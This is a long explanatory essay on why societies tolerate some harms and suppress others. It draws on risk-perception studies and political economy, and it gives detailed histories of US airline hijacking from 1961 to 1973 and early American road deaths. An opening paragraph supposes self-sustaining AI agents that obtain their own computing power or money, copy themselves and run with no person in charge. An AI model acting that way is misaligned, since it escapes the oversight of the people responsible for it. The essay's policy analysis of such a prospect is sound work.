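# Why societies live with some harms and stamp out others, and where self-sustaining AI agents would fall

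## What it means to tolerate a harm, and what might explain it

Road crashes kill more than 1.2 million people a year worldwide, according to a book excerpt by Vaclav Smil on Lit Hub, and governments treat those deaths as an ongoing problem to manage. Aircraft hijacking has killed far fewer people and has become rare, but airports still screen every passenger for weapons, half a century after a wave of hijackings in the United States led to the practice.

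Since the 1960s, engineers, psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied why societies tolerate some harms and stamp out others, mostly under the heading of acceptable risk. People live with road deaths, email spam and payment fraud. The same question now arises about self-sustaining AI agents, meaning AI systems that obtain their own computing power or money, copy themselves and keep running with no person in charge. People might tolerate a steady population of them, or they might pay every year to keep the number near zero.

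### Two ways of treating a harm, and four markers

A tolerated endemic harm continues at a roughly steady level. Authorities manage it rather than try to end it, and individual cases prompt no special public response. Under sustained suppression, authorities use costly measures to try to drive a harm to or near zero, and they keep those measures in place after it has become rare. Readers can use four markers to check which description fits a given case.

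| Marker | Tolerated endemic harm | Sustained suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Official aim | A lower rate, or no stated target | Zero, or as near to it as known methods allow |
| Response to one incident | Routine handling, such as a police report or an insurance claim | An official inquiry, often with new rules after it |
| Who pays for prevention and losses | Mostly victims, insurers and individual firms | Mostly the state, or a whole industry under a legal duty |
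| Once the harm has become rare | Measures shrink or lapse | Measures stay |

A society can tolerate a harm in this sense and still act against it. Carmakers, police forces and mail providers spend heavily on harms that nobody expects to end. A suppressed harm may also still occur. A hijacker may still succeed now and then, but hijacking counts as suppressed because of how people respond when one does.

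A stated aim is a weaker marker than spending, because a government can announce an aim of zero and put little money or law behind it. The fourth marker cannot be applied to a harm that has never become rare. Measures that remain after a harm becomes rare may be what keeps it rare, so their survival alone does not prove overreaction.

Tolerating a harm also falls short of approving of it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive calls a risk tolerable when people accept it until a more attractive trade-off turns up. He adds that people choose a course of action, such as driving home, and accept the risk that comes with it, rather than accepting risks in isolation. The same person may take a larger risk for a larger benefit, or delay the trip until long after the bars have closed. When the US Environmental Protection Agency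 surveyed official standards in the 1980s, it found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in every case. It instead listed considerations, including how severe, certain, reversible and familiar the harm is, whether people take it on voluntarily, whether anyone compensates them, and what advantages the activity brings.

### Eight possible explanations

Someone explaining why societies tolerate spam would probably name four features: the losses are small and scattered, nobody dies, filters catch most of it, and the senders are hard to find. Each might also help explain why societies tolerate other harms.

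A loss is diffuse when it is spread over so many people that each has little reason to act on it. If diffuse loss explains tolerance, societies should tolerate harms that take a little from many people, even when the total is enormous, and suppress harms that fall heavily on a few. Evidence against this explanation would include fraud that the public tolerates even though it takes individual victims' savings, or an expensive public campaign against a nuisance that does each person almost no harm.

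The absence of deaths is a weaker explanation for tolerance than it looks, at least in its simplest form, because people tolerate road traffic even though it kills on a vast scale. A better version separates statistical deaths, which appear only in aggregate figures and can't be traced to a particular event or cause, from identified deaths, in which a known person dies in a publicly known event. It predicts that societies suppress harms that cause identified deaths but not those that cause only statistical deaths. Many deaths from smoking fit, since a doctor can seldom prove that tobacco caused a given tumour. Road deaths fit badly, because each involves a known person killed at a particular place and time. People may tolerate them because few die in any single event. Smil reports that more than 90 percent of fatal collisions kill one person. Costly suppression of a harm that has killed nobody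 would also count against this explanation.

Private mitigation is protection or compensation that firms and individuals supply, such as filters, insurance and refunds. It lowers the pressure on the state to act. If it explains tolerance, then tolerance should last as long as the filters work and the refunds arrive, and should weaken when they fail or become expensive. A harm that the state tolerates even though victims have neither protection nor compensation would count against this explanation. Any test has to establish whether mitigation came before tolerance, because firms may have built the protection only after the state had failed to act.

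The last feature suggested by spam is the lack of a culpable actor, meaning a person, company or state that others can name, blame, and make stop or pay. If this factor matters, societies should suppress harms that have a culpable actor, or at least make that actor stop. Nobody can blame an insect, so a long and costly public campaign to wipe out an insect pest would be evidence against this explanation. So would a tolerated harm whose perpetrators everyone can name.

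The most obvious rival explanation is that people tolerate a harm because they benefit from the activity that causes it. They put up with road deaths because they want to travel, and if this is right, they should not tolerate a harm whose source nobody would miss. Spam and fraud are hard to explain this way, since they benefit hardly anyone but the perpetrator. Defenders of this view can reply that the benefit lies in cheap open email and fast payments, which strict controls would damage. That reply is fair only if they can say what ordinary users would lose under those controls, since some benefit can be found next to any harm.

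A simpler explanation is that people tolerate the harms they cannot feasibly suppress. Suppression is feasible when a known method can reduce a harm faster than it renews itself, at a price someone will pay. If this explanation is right, people will stop tolerating a harm and suppress it once a workable method arrives. Evidence against it would include an affordable, proven method that goes unused for decades, or decades of heavy spending on a harm that does not fall. The price condition could make the explanation circular, because whether someone will pay is close to what it is meant to explain. A fair test therefore has to specify the method and its cost before anyone looks at the outcome.

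Fear that a small harm could grow into a catastrophe would explain why societies spend an amount on suppressing it that looks out of proportion to its present losses. On this view, people tolerate a big harm if they expect its worst year to look much like its average year. Smil makes a related claim, though he doesn't test it, when he writes that societies would never put up with recurrent industrial accidents or collapsing bridges and buildings near large cities, even if these killed only about a tenth as many people as roads do. If authorities left a harm alone even though its route to disaster was widely understood, that would be evidence against this explanation.

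If novelty explains why societies suppress some harms, they should respond to a new harm with alarm and strict measures, then relax as people grow used to it. Only a case with a record of many years can test that. A new harm that spread without much alarm would count against this explanation, as would an old, familiar one that governments have never stopped suppressing.

Several of these factors tend to occur together. A harm with diffuse losses usually lacks identified deaths too, and often has no visible culprit. A handful of cases is too few to determine the weight of each of eight overlapping factors, but a single clear counterexample can show that a factor is not necessary for tolerance, or not sufficient for it.

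### What accident records seemed to show

The list draws on research into how people perceive risk and into who organises politically. Work on perception goes back to the engineer Chauncey Starr's 1969 article *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, which tried to infer from accident statistics what risks Americans were willing to accept. Starr reasoned that society had arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction, so the death rates of long-established activities should show what those balances were. This method of inferring what people want from what they have done is called revealed preferences.

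Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, retraced his steps. Starr assumed that national accident records show consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind them last long enough to predict future choices. He compared miners' accident rates with their wages, and then plotted the risks and benefits of several common activities, some voluntary and some not. He drew three tentative conclusions:

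- The public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- The acceptable risk R rises with about the third power of the benefit B, so that R ∝ B³ and a doubled benefit goes with an eightfold risk.
- The death rate from disease seems to serve as a psychological yardstick for other risks.

Otway and Cohen then refitted Starr's data and found that little of the arithmetic held up. The cubic relation for miners depended on treating the whole wage as payment for danger. Once they subtracted $2.00 an hour as ordinary pay for the work, the relation between risk and the remaining wage became essentially linear. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8 rather than 3. The involuntary curve was based on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards and had placed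 that point arbitrarily. The other three points gave roughly a sixth power. The two fitted curves cross, so the gap between them is not a constant factor of a thousand. The inputs were also uncertain. Starr put the yearly benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100.

They did not dispute that control over a risk, and the chance to avoid it, matter to people. But Starr counted motor vehicles among the involuntary risks, while Smil calls driving largely voluntary and uses that to explain why societies tolerate the deaths. If driving, the leading case, can be classed either way, voluntariness does not explain much about why it is tolerated. Voluntariness also fails to separate spam from hijacking, since nobody volunteers for either. The eight factors therefore include benefits, to which Starr also gave weight,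 but not voluntariness.

### What people said when researchers asked them

In 1978, Fischhoff and four colleagues surveyed people directly instead of inferring preferences from death rates. The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Some judged the benefit to society of each of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power, while others judged the risk of death from each. All of them then said how much safer or riskier each would have to be to reach an acceptable level, and rated each on nine seven-point scales, including how voluntary, new, controllable and dreaded the risk was.

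The ratings on the nine scales overlapped heavily, and two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. The first, later named dread risk, covered consequences that are catastrophic, likely to be fatal and dreaded at gut level. The second, unknown risk, covered hazards that are new, delayed in their effects, and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed to them. These dimensions are the source of two candidate explanations, novelty and fear of escalation. Participants also accepted somewhat higher risks from activities they thought more beneficial. The correlation was 0.42 among those who rated risks first and 0.31 among those who rated benefits first. Participants thought half of the current risk levels were too high.

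Ignorance of the death toll does not explain why such people lived with cars. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a set of teaching notes, lists death estimates from League of Women Voters members beside technical ones. The members put motor vehicle deaths at 28,000, against a technical estimate of 50,000, but this was still well above their figures for alcohol and smoking. For smoking they guessed 6,900 where the technical estimate was 150,000, an error of more than twentyfold. The contrast fits the idea that people overlook deaths that can't be traced to a particular event. Handguns are an exception, because the members guessed 3,000 deaths against a technical estimate of 17,000, even though a shooting is about as traceable as an event can be.

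In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study as closely as they could, with the same 30 items and nine scales. In August 2013, they recruited 83 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They dropped eight who had not read the instructions, which left 42 people judging benefits and 33 judging risks. The table shows the main comparisons.

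| Result | 1978 | 2013 data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that a risk should be lower | 50% | 25.8% |
| Judgments that a risk is acceptable as it is | 40% | 66.4% |
| Correlation of perceived risk with the reduction people want (risk group; benefit group) | 0.66; 0.75 | 0.19; 0.25, neither significant |
| Correlation of perceived benefit with acceptable risk (risk group; benefit group) | 0.42; 0.31 | −0.19; −0.12, neither significant |
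| Share of variation in the nine scales that each dimension explains (unknown; dread) | 59%; 21% | 47%; 37% |

People ranked the hazards in nearly the same order as they had 35 years earlier, with a rank correlation between the two studies of 0.83 for risks and 0.91 for benefits. The same two dimensions also reappeared, though dread now carried more weight and included much of what people feel about involuntary and uncontrollable risks.

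Two findings about acceptance, which matter more here, failed to replicate. In the newer data, people no longer wanted larger reductions in the risks they thought greatest, and they no longer accepted more risk in exchange for more benefit. The two dimensions together explained 60 percent of the variation in perceived risk across the 30 items but only 21 percent of the variation in acceptable risk, and adding perceived benefit improved neither figure. The survey method therefore predicts what frightens people fairly well but what they will tolerate rather poorly. The evidence on novelty is also mixed. Newer hazards seemed riskier when the other scales were held constant, but hazards that scored high on the unknown dimension as a whole seemed less risky.

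The answers about motor vehicles best show the difference between tolerance and approval. Participants in the risk group said that driving would have to become 7.9 times safer to be acceptable, and those in the benefit group said 4.7 times. For commercial aviation the figures were 0.7 and 0.8, so people thought flying could be somewhat riskier than it is and still be acceptable. Yet airports screen everyone. If those answers are sincere, people live with a number of road deaths that they do not find acceptable, which is close to the British regulator's sense of "tolerable". The exact numbers deserve little trust, however. The same 33 people wanted skiing to become 12 times safer and thought the risk from handguns was about right. Fox-Glassman and Weber also warn that neither sample is large enough for a quantitative comparison between the two studies.

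The list of 30 hazards is also limited to lawful activities, occupations and products that are useful to someone, and it leaves out spam, fraud and hijacking. The people judging risk were told to consider the chance of dying. Ratings of food colouring and power mowers can suggest that dread and novelty matter, but they cannot show how people treat harms that an adversary inflicts on purpose, or harms that take money but kill no one.

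### Which losers organise

The idea of diffuse loss comes from political economy. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why large groups with a common interest often fail to act on it. Suppose ending a harm costs C and is worth V to a whole group, and one member's share of that value is F. That member gains from paying for it alone only if F × V is greater than C. If 100 million people each lose $10 a year, V is $1 billion a year, and a successful $1 million campaign would repay the group a thousandfold in its first year. But each victim would recover only $10 in that year. Each also benefits whether or not they contribute, so each has reason to leave the work to others.

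If three companies share the same loss, the result changes, because each has about $333 million at stake and can easily see whether the other two are paying. Olson concluded that small groups with large stakes tend to organise, while large groups with small stakes do so only under compulsion or when members get something that outsiders do not, such as insurance or a professional journal. The argument does not depend on fear, and it would hold even if people perceived every risk perfectly.

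In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs are concentrated or spread out. When a policy benefits a few people and spreads its costs thinly over many, the few usually get their way, which Wilson called client politics. When a reform would benefit many people a little each and impose its costs on a few, the few have a strong reason to resist, and the reform should normally fail. Wilson attributed the exceptions to policy entrepreneurs, who speak for people who have not organised and use a scandal or crisis to put opponents on the defensive. The standard example is Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s. The scandal or crisis is often a trigger event, meaning a single incident after which people begin to suppress a harm they had tolerated.

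The way costs are spread may also help explain why measures to suppress a harm stay in place. The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argue in *Risk within Reason* that extravagance is likely when the people who bear a risk do not share in the cost of reducing it. When the cost of a security rule is spread across millions of ticket prices or tax bills, hardly anyone has a reason to campaign for its repeal, while the firms and agencies that carry it out have a good reason to defend it. Diffuse costs could therefore help a suppression measure survive, much as diffuse losses help a harm stay tolerated. Whether the resulting differences in treatment are justified is a separate dispute.

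This political account predicts that organised losers, or an entrepreneur with a trigger event to use, will appear before costly measures do. Suppression that arrived without either would count against the account. Road deaths show that organisation matters as well as the size of each loss. A family that loses someone in a crash has suffered about as concentrated a loss as there is, but it has no prior tie to the thousands of other families in the same position and meets them, if at all, only afterwards. Airline pilots, by contrast, already had a union when the hijackings began.

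## Aircraft hijacking in the United States, 1961 to 1973

The pilots' union asked for passenger searches in 1961, the year of the first hijacking of an American airliner, but airlines did not screen every passenger until January 1973. For most of the years between, the United States tolerated hijacking, and airlines treated it as an operating cost. The country then suppressed it within a few months. Because the same crime in the same industry was first tolerated and then suppressed, this case tests the eight explanations more cleanly than a comparison between two unrelated harms, which would differ in nearly every way.

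### Complying with the hijacker

The law set severe penalties for hijacking early on, but attempts to prevent it were weak. A hijacker diverted a National Airlines flight from Miami to Cuba on 1 May 1961, and by September Congress had set a minimum sentence of 20 years and a maximum of death. *Skyjacking Crime Control Models* (Minor, 1975) recounts that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised airlines to arm their crews, but the airlines declined because they thought a gun battle in the air more dangerous than obeying a hijacker. Three airlines asked regulators for permission to turn away anyone who refused a search, but the industry never adopted searches, for fear of offending passengers. In 1964 the FAA ordered crews to lock cockpit doors in flight. This did little, since a hijacker could still threaten the cabin crew, and the agency partly withdrew the order sixteen months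 later.

Hijackings were rare until 1968. The table gives the yearly figures from the Federal Aviation Administration's *Hijacking Statistics* (1975), which include failed attempts. It leaves out private planes and helicopters.

| Year | Attempts on US airliners | Of these, hijacker boarded in a US city | Hijacker reached his destination or goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–67 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 1968 | 17 | 16 | 13 |
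| 1969 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| 1970 | 25 | 20 | 17 |
| 1971 | 25 | 23 | 11 |
| 1972 | 27 | 27 | 8 |
| 1973 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1974 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the economist Landes counts 124 hijackings from 1968 to 1972, which matches the total for flights boarded in American cities. He also calculates the share of hijackers caught within a year, which fell from 80 percent in 1961–65 to 15 percent in 1968, when most hijackers got to Cuba and stayed there. The share then rose to 60 percent in 1972 and 100 percent from 1973 to 1976.

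Airlines adapted to the diversions. By 1968, according to Reason's *Skyjackings Like the Egypt Air Takeover Tuesday Were Once Common*, every airliner carried charts of the Caribbean whatever its destination, and Cuba charged an average of $7,500 to return an aircraft. The State Department proposed free one-way flights to Cuba for anyone who wanted to go, but Cuba refused.

*The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013) describes how airline lobbying kept stricter measures away. When the FAA convened a task force in February 1969, the airlines had enough influence in Washington to block anything that might inconvenience their customers, so the task force needed a measure travellers would barely notice. Its psychologist, John Dailey, wrote a checklist of behaviours to watch for at the ticket counter, such as paying in an unusual way or avoiding eye contact. Staff discreetly took aside anyone who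 matched it and checked them with a metal detector. In a trial at nine airports, 1,268 of 226,000 passengers matched the checklist, and 24 of those were arrested on weapons or drugs charges. Airlines began to adopt the system voluntarily that November.

The screening depended on ticket agents staying alert. In June 1970, two overwhelmed agents in Phoenix, whose only metal detector had broken, gave each passenger a quick glance and let through a man carrying a pistol, a razor and a can of gasoline. The airlines also fought a ticket tax the Nixon administration proposed to fund armed guards on flights. By December 1970 the proposal had failed, and the planned force had shrunk from 4,000 guards to about 1,200.

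In a later interview with the radio station KCRW, Koerner said the airlines could put up with 25 to 35 hijackings a year because that cost far less than securing every airport in the country. He said a crew that obeyed usually got its passengers and plane back, and the airline usually recovered any ransom. This is a historian's paraphrase rather than an airline's own account, but it fits what the airlines did and the low risk of hijacking. Airliners made 5.1 million departures in the United States in 1970, and hijackers struck about one flight in 250,000. Lloyd's of London soon offered travellers insurance at $75 a flight, which paid $500 for each day of captivity and $5,000 for death or dismemberment.

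Few hijackings killed anyone. Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today* counts 46 deaths in 305 hijackings worldwide from 1968 to 1972, fewer than died on American roads on an average day. Even a killing did not bring change at first. In June 1971, a man without a boarding pass walked across the tarmac in Chicago, climbed the stairs of a TWA jet and shot dead Howard Franks, the first passenger to die in the wave of hijackings. TWA refused to alter its boarding procedures, and its spokesman asked whether critics expected airlines to keep everyone without a ticket out of the terminal.

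### Ransom, and then Oak Ridge

The hijackers' aims changed before the policy did. Landes found that 96 percent of offenders in 1969 were trying to reach Cuba, but only 25 percent in 1972. People in the United States had heard how Cuba treated hijackers, partly from those who had chosen to come home and face trial. Cuba also made hijacking a crime in October 1970.

Hijackers began to demand ransom instead of escape. Arthur Barkley, who boarded in Phoenix in June 1970, had a grievance over a tax bill of $471.78 and demanded $100 million from the Supreme Court. TWA, which had no procedure for extortion, brought him $100,750. This enraged him, and FBI agents captured him after he landed a second time to collect the rest. In November 1971, a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from a Northwest Orient jet with $200,000, and nobody has found him. Over the following year, seventeen others tried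 to copy him, demanding an average of more than $300,000. All of them failed, and three died. In September 1970, Palestinian militants had hijacked airliners to win the release of prisoners, and had destroyed four of the planes.

The FAA tightened its rules in stages during 1972. In January it ordered closer screening of passengers and baggage, but left airlines a choice of methods. In July it required security checks on shuttle flights and told airlines to have crews disarm or overpower hijackers where possible, which reversed years of advice to comply. In August it required airlines to search anyone who fitted the behavioural profile before letting them board. In October, four hijackers got round the checks by shooting their way onto a plane, killing a gate agent.

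On 10 November 1972, three men with guns and hand grenades hijacked Southern Airways Flight 49 over Alabama. They demanded $10 million, ten parachutes, ten bulletproof vests and a White House letter describing the money as a government grant. In Toronto, they turned down Southern's offer of $500,000. Koerner recounts that on the way south, one of them threatened over the radio to bomb Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site of a national laboratory with a nuclear reactor, if they did not get what they wanted. The plane circled the site for about an hour. In the Los Angeles Times' *Tennessee Narrowly Dodged Bullet in Tense ’72 Hijack Episode*, the co-pilot, Harold Johnson, recalls a fixed deadline and says he had no doubt that the plane would have dived.

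Southern collected all the money it could find, $2 million, and handed it over in Chattanooga. The hijackers didn't count it, and they broke their promise to release the passengers. They flew to Havana, where the authorities would not let them off the plane, and then to Florida, where FBI agents shot out the tyres and a hijacker shot Johnson in the arm. The damaged jet took off again and landed in Havana on a runway covered in foam. Cuban soldiers arrested the three men, and nobody died in the hijacking.

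Eight weeks later, on 5 January 1973, airports began screening every passenger electronically and inspecting every carry-on bag. In February, another rule put police at the checkpoints. That month the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial. Landes and Minor date the agreement to 15 February, but *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) dates it to 3 February.

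### What had changed by November 1972

The death toll explains the switch poorly. It rose in 1972, when 25 of the 46 deaths that Our World in Data counts worldwide occurred, but it remained tiny compared with other causes of death that governments were content to manage. The distinction between identified and statistical deaths does not help much either. Franks was a named man whose killing drew wide criticism of TWA, yet universal screening came a year and a half later, prompted by an incident in which no one died.

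Feasibility explains little of the timing either. The screening methods were available well before the autumn of 1972. The airlines' trade association was studying a Lockheed metal detector in 1968, three airlines were using detectors by early 1970, and searching a bag by hand needs no technology. Screening also turned out to be affordable, adding 59 cents to each flight coupon. In favor of the feasibility explanation, nobody had yet proved that universal screening would work. Minor argues that it could work because hijacking happens only in airports and aircraft, which their managers already controlled closely. Hijackers, unlike most criminals, have to pass through a gate. This makes hijacking unusually easy to suppress, but it was already true in 1961.

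Hijackers were also culpable throughout, and often known by name, though until 1973 many were out of reach in Cuba. The strictest response came in the crime's twelfth year, the reverse of what we would expect if novelty explained it. The benefit explanation fits somewhat better. Nobody benefited from hijacking itself, but airlines believed that passengers valued walking from the kerb to the plane without a search. They seem to have misjudged their customers, since most of the people taken aside for checking in Dailey's trial said they were glad someone was doing something, and most travellers accepted universal screening when it came.

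The organised groups harmed by hijacking behaved in a more complicated way than Olson's argument suggests. The pilots were a small group with a great deal at stake, and they pressed for action from the first year, including through a 24-hour worldwide strike. The airlines were an even smaller and richer group, and they also lost money to hijackers. But they expected to lose more from screening, so they used their influence to prevent it. Concentrated losses produce pressure for suppression only if the losers expect to lose less from suppression than from the harm.

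Flight 49 changed that expectation. On Koerner's account, the airlines dropped their resistance once they realised that a plane could become a weapon of mass destruction and that one such attack could destroy their business. This is the best evidence in this case that fear of escalation mattered, but it is imperfect because the danger had been visible earlier. When Barkley circled Washington in 1970, the air force sent up four fighters in case he tried to crash into a populated area, and airlines kept boarding passengers as before. The threat to Oak Ridge may also have been smaller than it looked. A former spokesman for the site thought a crash would have demolished the reactor building but most of the radioactivity would have stayed on government land.

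Private mitigation failed on the same flight. Airlines had tolerated hijackings because they believed that a crew who gave in would get everyone home. Southern gave in and paid all the money it could raise, but still did not get its passengers back. The effects of these two changes can't be separated, since both happened within 32 hours and the FAA had already been tightening its rules for a year. Flight 49 seems to have removed the main opposition to screening rather than brought screening about on its own.

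### What screening achieved, and its price

Landes estimated how many hijackings the new measures prevented. He used figures from before 1973 to relate the number of hijackings in each quarter to the chance of arrest, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He then projected hijackings forward to the third quarter of 1976, assuming that universal screening had never begun and that the chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level. He put the 1972 chance of arrest at 81 percent for this projection, although his summary of the yearly record gives 60 percent. He projected 41 to 60 more hijackings than the 11 that took place.

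To estimate the cost, he began with the $71.56 million that airlines and airports spent on screening in 1974, far below the $120 million to $150 million a year that officials and the industry had forecast. He assumed the same real spending in the other years, added the federal government's spending on equipment, and subtracted what it saved by cutting back on air marshals and other security staff. The net cost was $194.24 million in 1974 dollars. If screening accounts for all of the estimated 41 to 60 hijackings prevented, each one cost between $3.24 million and $4.74 million to prevent. If the agreement with Cuba accounts for the whole rise in arrests after 1972, the cost per hijacking prevented could be as high as $9.25 million. He did not include the time passengers spent waiting.

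The added cost was about 26 cents per boarding passenger. Landes calculated that this was worth paying only if the harm to the average hijacked passenger was equivalent to losing between $76,718 and $219,221.

These figures make the airlines' old policy look less foolish than it does in hindsight. Minor notes that flights to Cuba cost relatively little and that airlines recovered almost all the ransom money they paid, even though the average payment was more than $400,000. Spending at least $3 million to prevent one more hijacking would therefore have cost an airline more than it saved. The spending made sense only if passengers' fear and lost time were given great weight, or if screening might also prevent a rare disaster, a benefit that averages from the hijackings of 1961 to 1972 could not measure.

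Dugan and colleagues tested the effect on a larger scale, using data on 826 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1947 and 1985. They used a hazard model, a statistical method, to estimate how soon one attempt followed another. They had to treat the metal detectors, the police at checkpoints and the agreement with Cuba as a single measure because all three took effect within about a month. After that month, the rate of new attempts on flights from American airports was about 80 percent lower than the model would otherwise predict. A hijacker's chance of success on such a flight fell from 30 percent to 5 percent.

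Dugan and colleagues also found that the measures reduced hijackings without a terrorist motive by a statistically significant amount, but not those with one. The estimated rate of terrorist hijackings fell too, by a little under half, compared with a little over 60 percent for the others. With only 123 terrorist cases, a drop of that size could be chance, and so could the difference between the two groups, as they acknowledge. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, so the result mostly concerns countries that brought in metal detectors later and at different times. It is still plausible that checkpoints deter determined killers least. In February 1974, Samuel Byck shot dead an airport policeman and a co-pilot while trying to seize a plane, then killed himself.

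### Whether the wave was already fading

As one kind of hijacking declined another replaced it, and the number of flights hijacked from American cities rose from 20 in 1970 to 23 in 1971 and 27 in 1972. Some observers at the time thought hijacking was a craze that would have ended without any screening, and part of it was ending. Few people still wanted to go to Cuba by 1972, and only one of the eighteen hijackers who tried to parachute away with a ransom had succeeded. Landes himself thought the poor odds had ended such attempts before universal screening began. Airlines had also modified the rear doors of the jets that these hijackers favoured, so that they would not open in flight.

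The drop in 1973 was also much steeper in the United States than elsewhere. By Minor's count, which includes private aircraft, attempts on American planes fell from 31 in 1972 to 2 in 1973, while attempts in the rest of the world fell from 31 to 20. If hijacking had been a worldwide fashion that was fading, the two declines should have been more similar.

Landes tested the idea more formally by using the number of foreign hijackings to measure the strength of the fashion for hijacking. His estimates imply that there would have been 19 to 23 fewer American hijackings from 1968 to 1972 if the fashion had been half as strong, and 68 to 78 fewer if the authorities had caught 80 percent of hijackers instead of 45 percent. He also checked whether American arrests and sentences appeared to affect hijackings abroad, as they should if their link to American hijackings were a coincidence of timing.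 He found no significant effect. Foreign hijackings are a rough measure of the fashion, because other countries were also changing their security.

Imitation and screening are compatible explanations. Dugan and colleagues found that attempts came faster after several successful hijackings close together. They also summarise a 1986 study by Holden, which estimated that each successful ransom hijacking in the United States prompted two more attempts on average, and each successful diversion prompted 0.75. Because successful hijackings led to more attempts, measures that made success rare could prevent more hijackings than guards stopped at the gate.

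### Screening after the wave

Within months, in June 1973, the FAA said it was considering relaxing the rules and returning to a version of the behavioural profile. Minor reports that public opposition was so strong that the agency had to announce it would not relax security. The cost was spread thinly and drew little opposition, though some business travellers complained about delays. Searching passengers without a warrant or any particular suspicion raised a constitutional question, and most of the resulting arrests were for drugs or other non-violent offences, but the searches continued.

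Some hijackings still occurred despite screening. The Heritage Foundation's *Facts and Figures About Terrorism* lists 2 hijackings of American aircraft in 1976, 11 in 1979 and 21 in 1980. *Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings*, a table based on FAA data, lists none in the United States from 1991 through 2000, when airports continued to screen every passenger.

Airlines and the government argued in 1973 about who should pay for screening, and they settled on making the airlines responsible while letting them hire contractors. Koerner says the work went to the lowest bidder, who employed badly paid and poorly trained staff, and he counts this among the causes of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The hijackers that day deliberately crashed the planes, as the men on Flight 49 had threatened to do, and the attacks killed 2,996 people.

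Governments responded by adding to the measures of 1973. Airlines fitted many aircraft with reinforced, bulletproof cockpit doors, airports screened passengers more strictly, and countries that had checked domestic travellers at random or not at all made checks standard. The checks were still in place in 2017, when Our World in Data found very few hijackings since these changes and almost no deaths from them.

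## Road deaths

Societies tolerate road deaths even though they far outnumber deaths from hijacking. Crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (World Health Organization, 2026). Road injuries are the leading cause of death among people aged 5 to 29.

Global road deaths are falling slowly. According to WHO, the death rate fell by 21 percent between 2011 and 2025. *WHO new data*, a version of the announcement published by the road-safety charity iRAP, reports that the number of deaths fell by only 9 percent over the same years. About 92 percent of the deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which have around 60 percent of the world's vehicles, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). In the decade to 2021, deaths fell by 36 percent in WHO's European region and rose by 17 percent in its African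 region, while the rate in the Americas did not change.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 39,254 deaths for 2024, a rate of 1.19. The agency estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026). Since 2014, yearly deaths have stayed between about 32,700 and 43,200. They rose by almost 6,900 between 2019 and 2021, more than twice the number killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001, but no safety measure comparable to airport passenger screening followed.

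In a U.S. Department of Transportation statement, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) refers to the agency's "goal of eliminating fatalities". In 2026, however, NHTSA gave carmakers two more years to fit automatic emergency braking to new cars and light trucks. The agency's own analysis had found that the rule would prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries once fully phased in, as Potter (2026) reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*.

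### How Americans got used to it

City dwellers did not accept these deaths at first. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), a history of how their attitude changed, estimates that traffic killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Most people then saw the street as a public space where anyone could walk and children could play. They blamed the driver if a car going faster than a horse hit someone.

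Courts and newspapers mostly agreed. A New York judge said in 1923 that nobody had an inherent right to run an automobile, according to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*. A safety expert complained that juries made the car's owner pay no matter who was at fault. Also in 1923, the St. Louis Post-Dispatch called a driver's plea of unavoidable accident "the perjury of a murderer", even where a child had darted into the road, according to the University of Virginia. During safety weeks, cities held parades with floats that portrayed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to their children. The public therefore had identified victims to mourn and someone to blame, two of the conditions that are supposed to lead a society to stamp out a harm.

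The obvious remedy was to slow cars down. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour, but police could hardly enforce limits that low. Some people therefore wanted every car to have a mechanical governor that capped its speed. When a magazine surveyed police chiefs, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them.

Cincinnati put the idea to a vote in November 1923. Norton reports that 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the city's population, had signed petitions for an ordinance limiting cars to 25 miles an hour. Cincinnati Magazine gives the result as 14,012 in favour and 92,427 against. The campaign for the measure spent $1,392.66, all of it from one manufacturer, Walter Pentlarge, who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. Its opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors. They warned that the ordinance would build a wall around the city and ruin its trade,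 and pointed out that a driver could still coast downhill at any speed. Cars killed 103 people in Cincinnati in 1923 and 201 in 1934.

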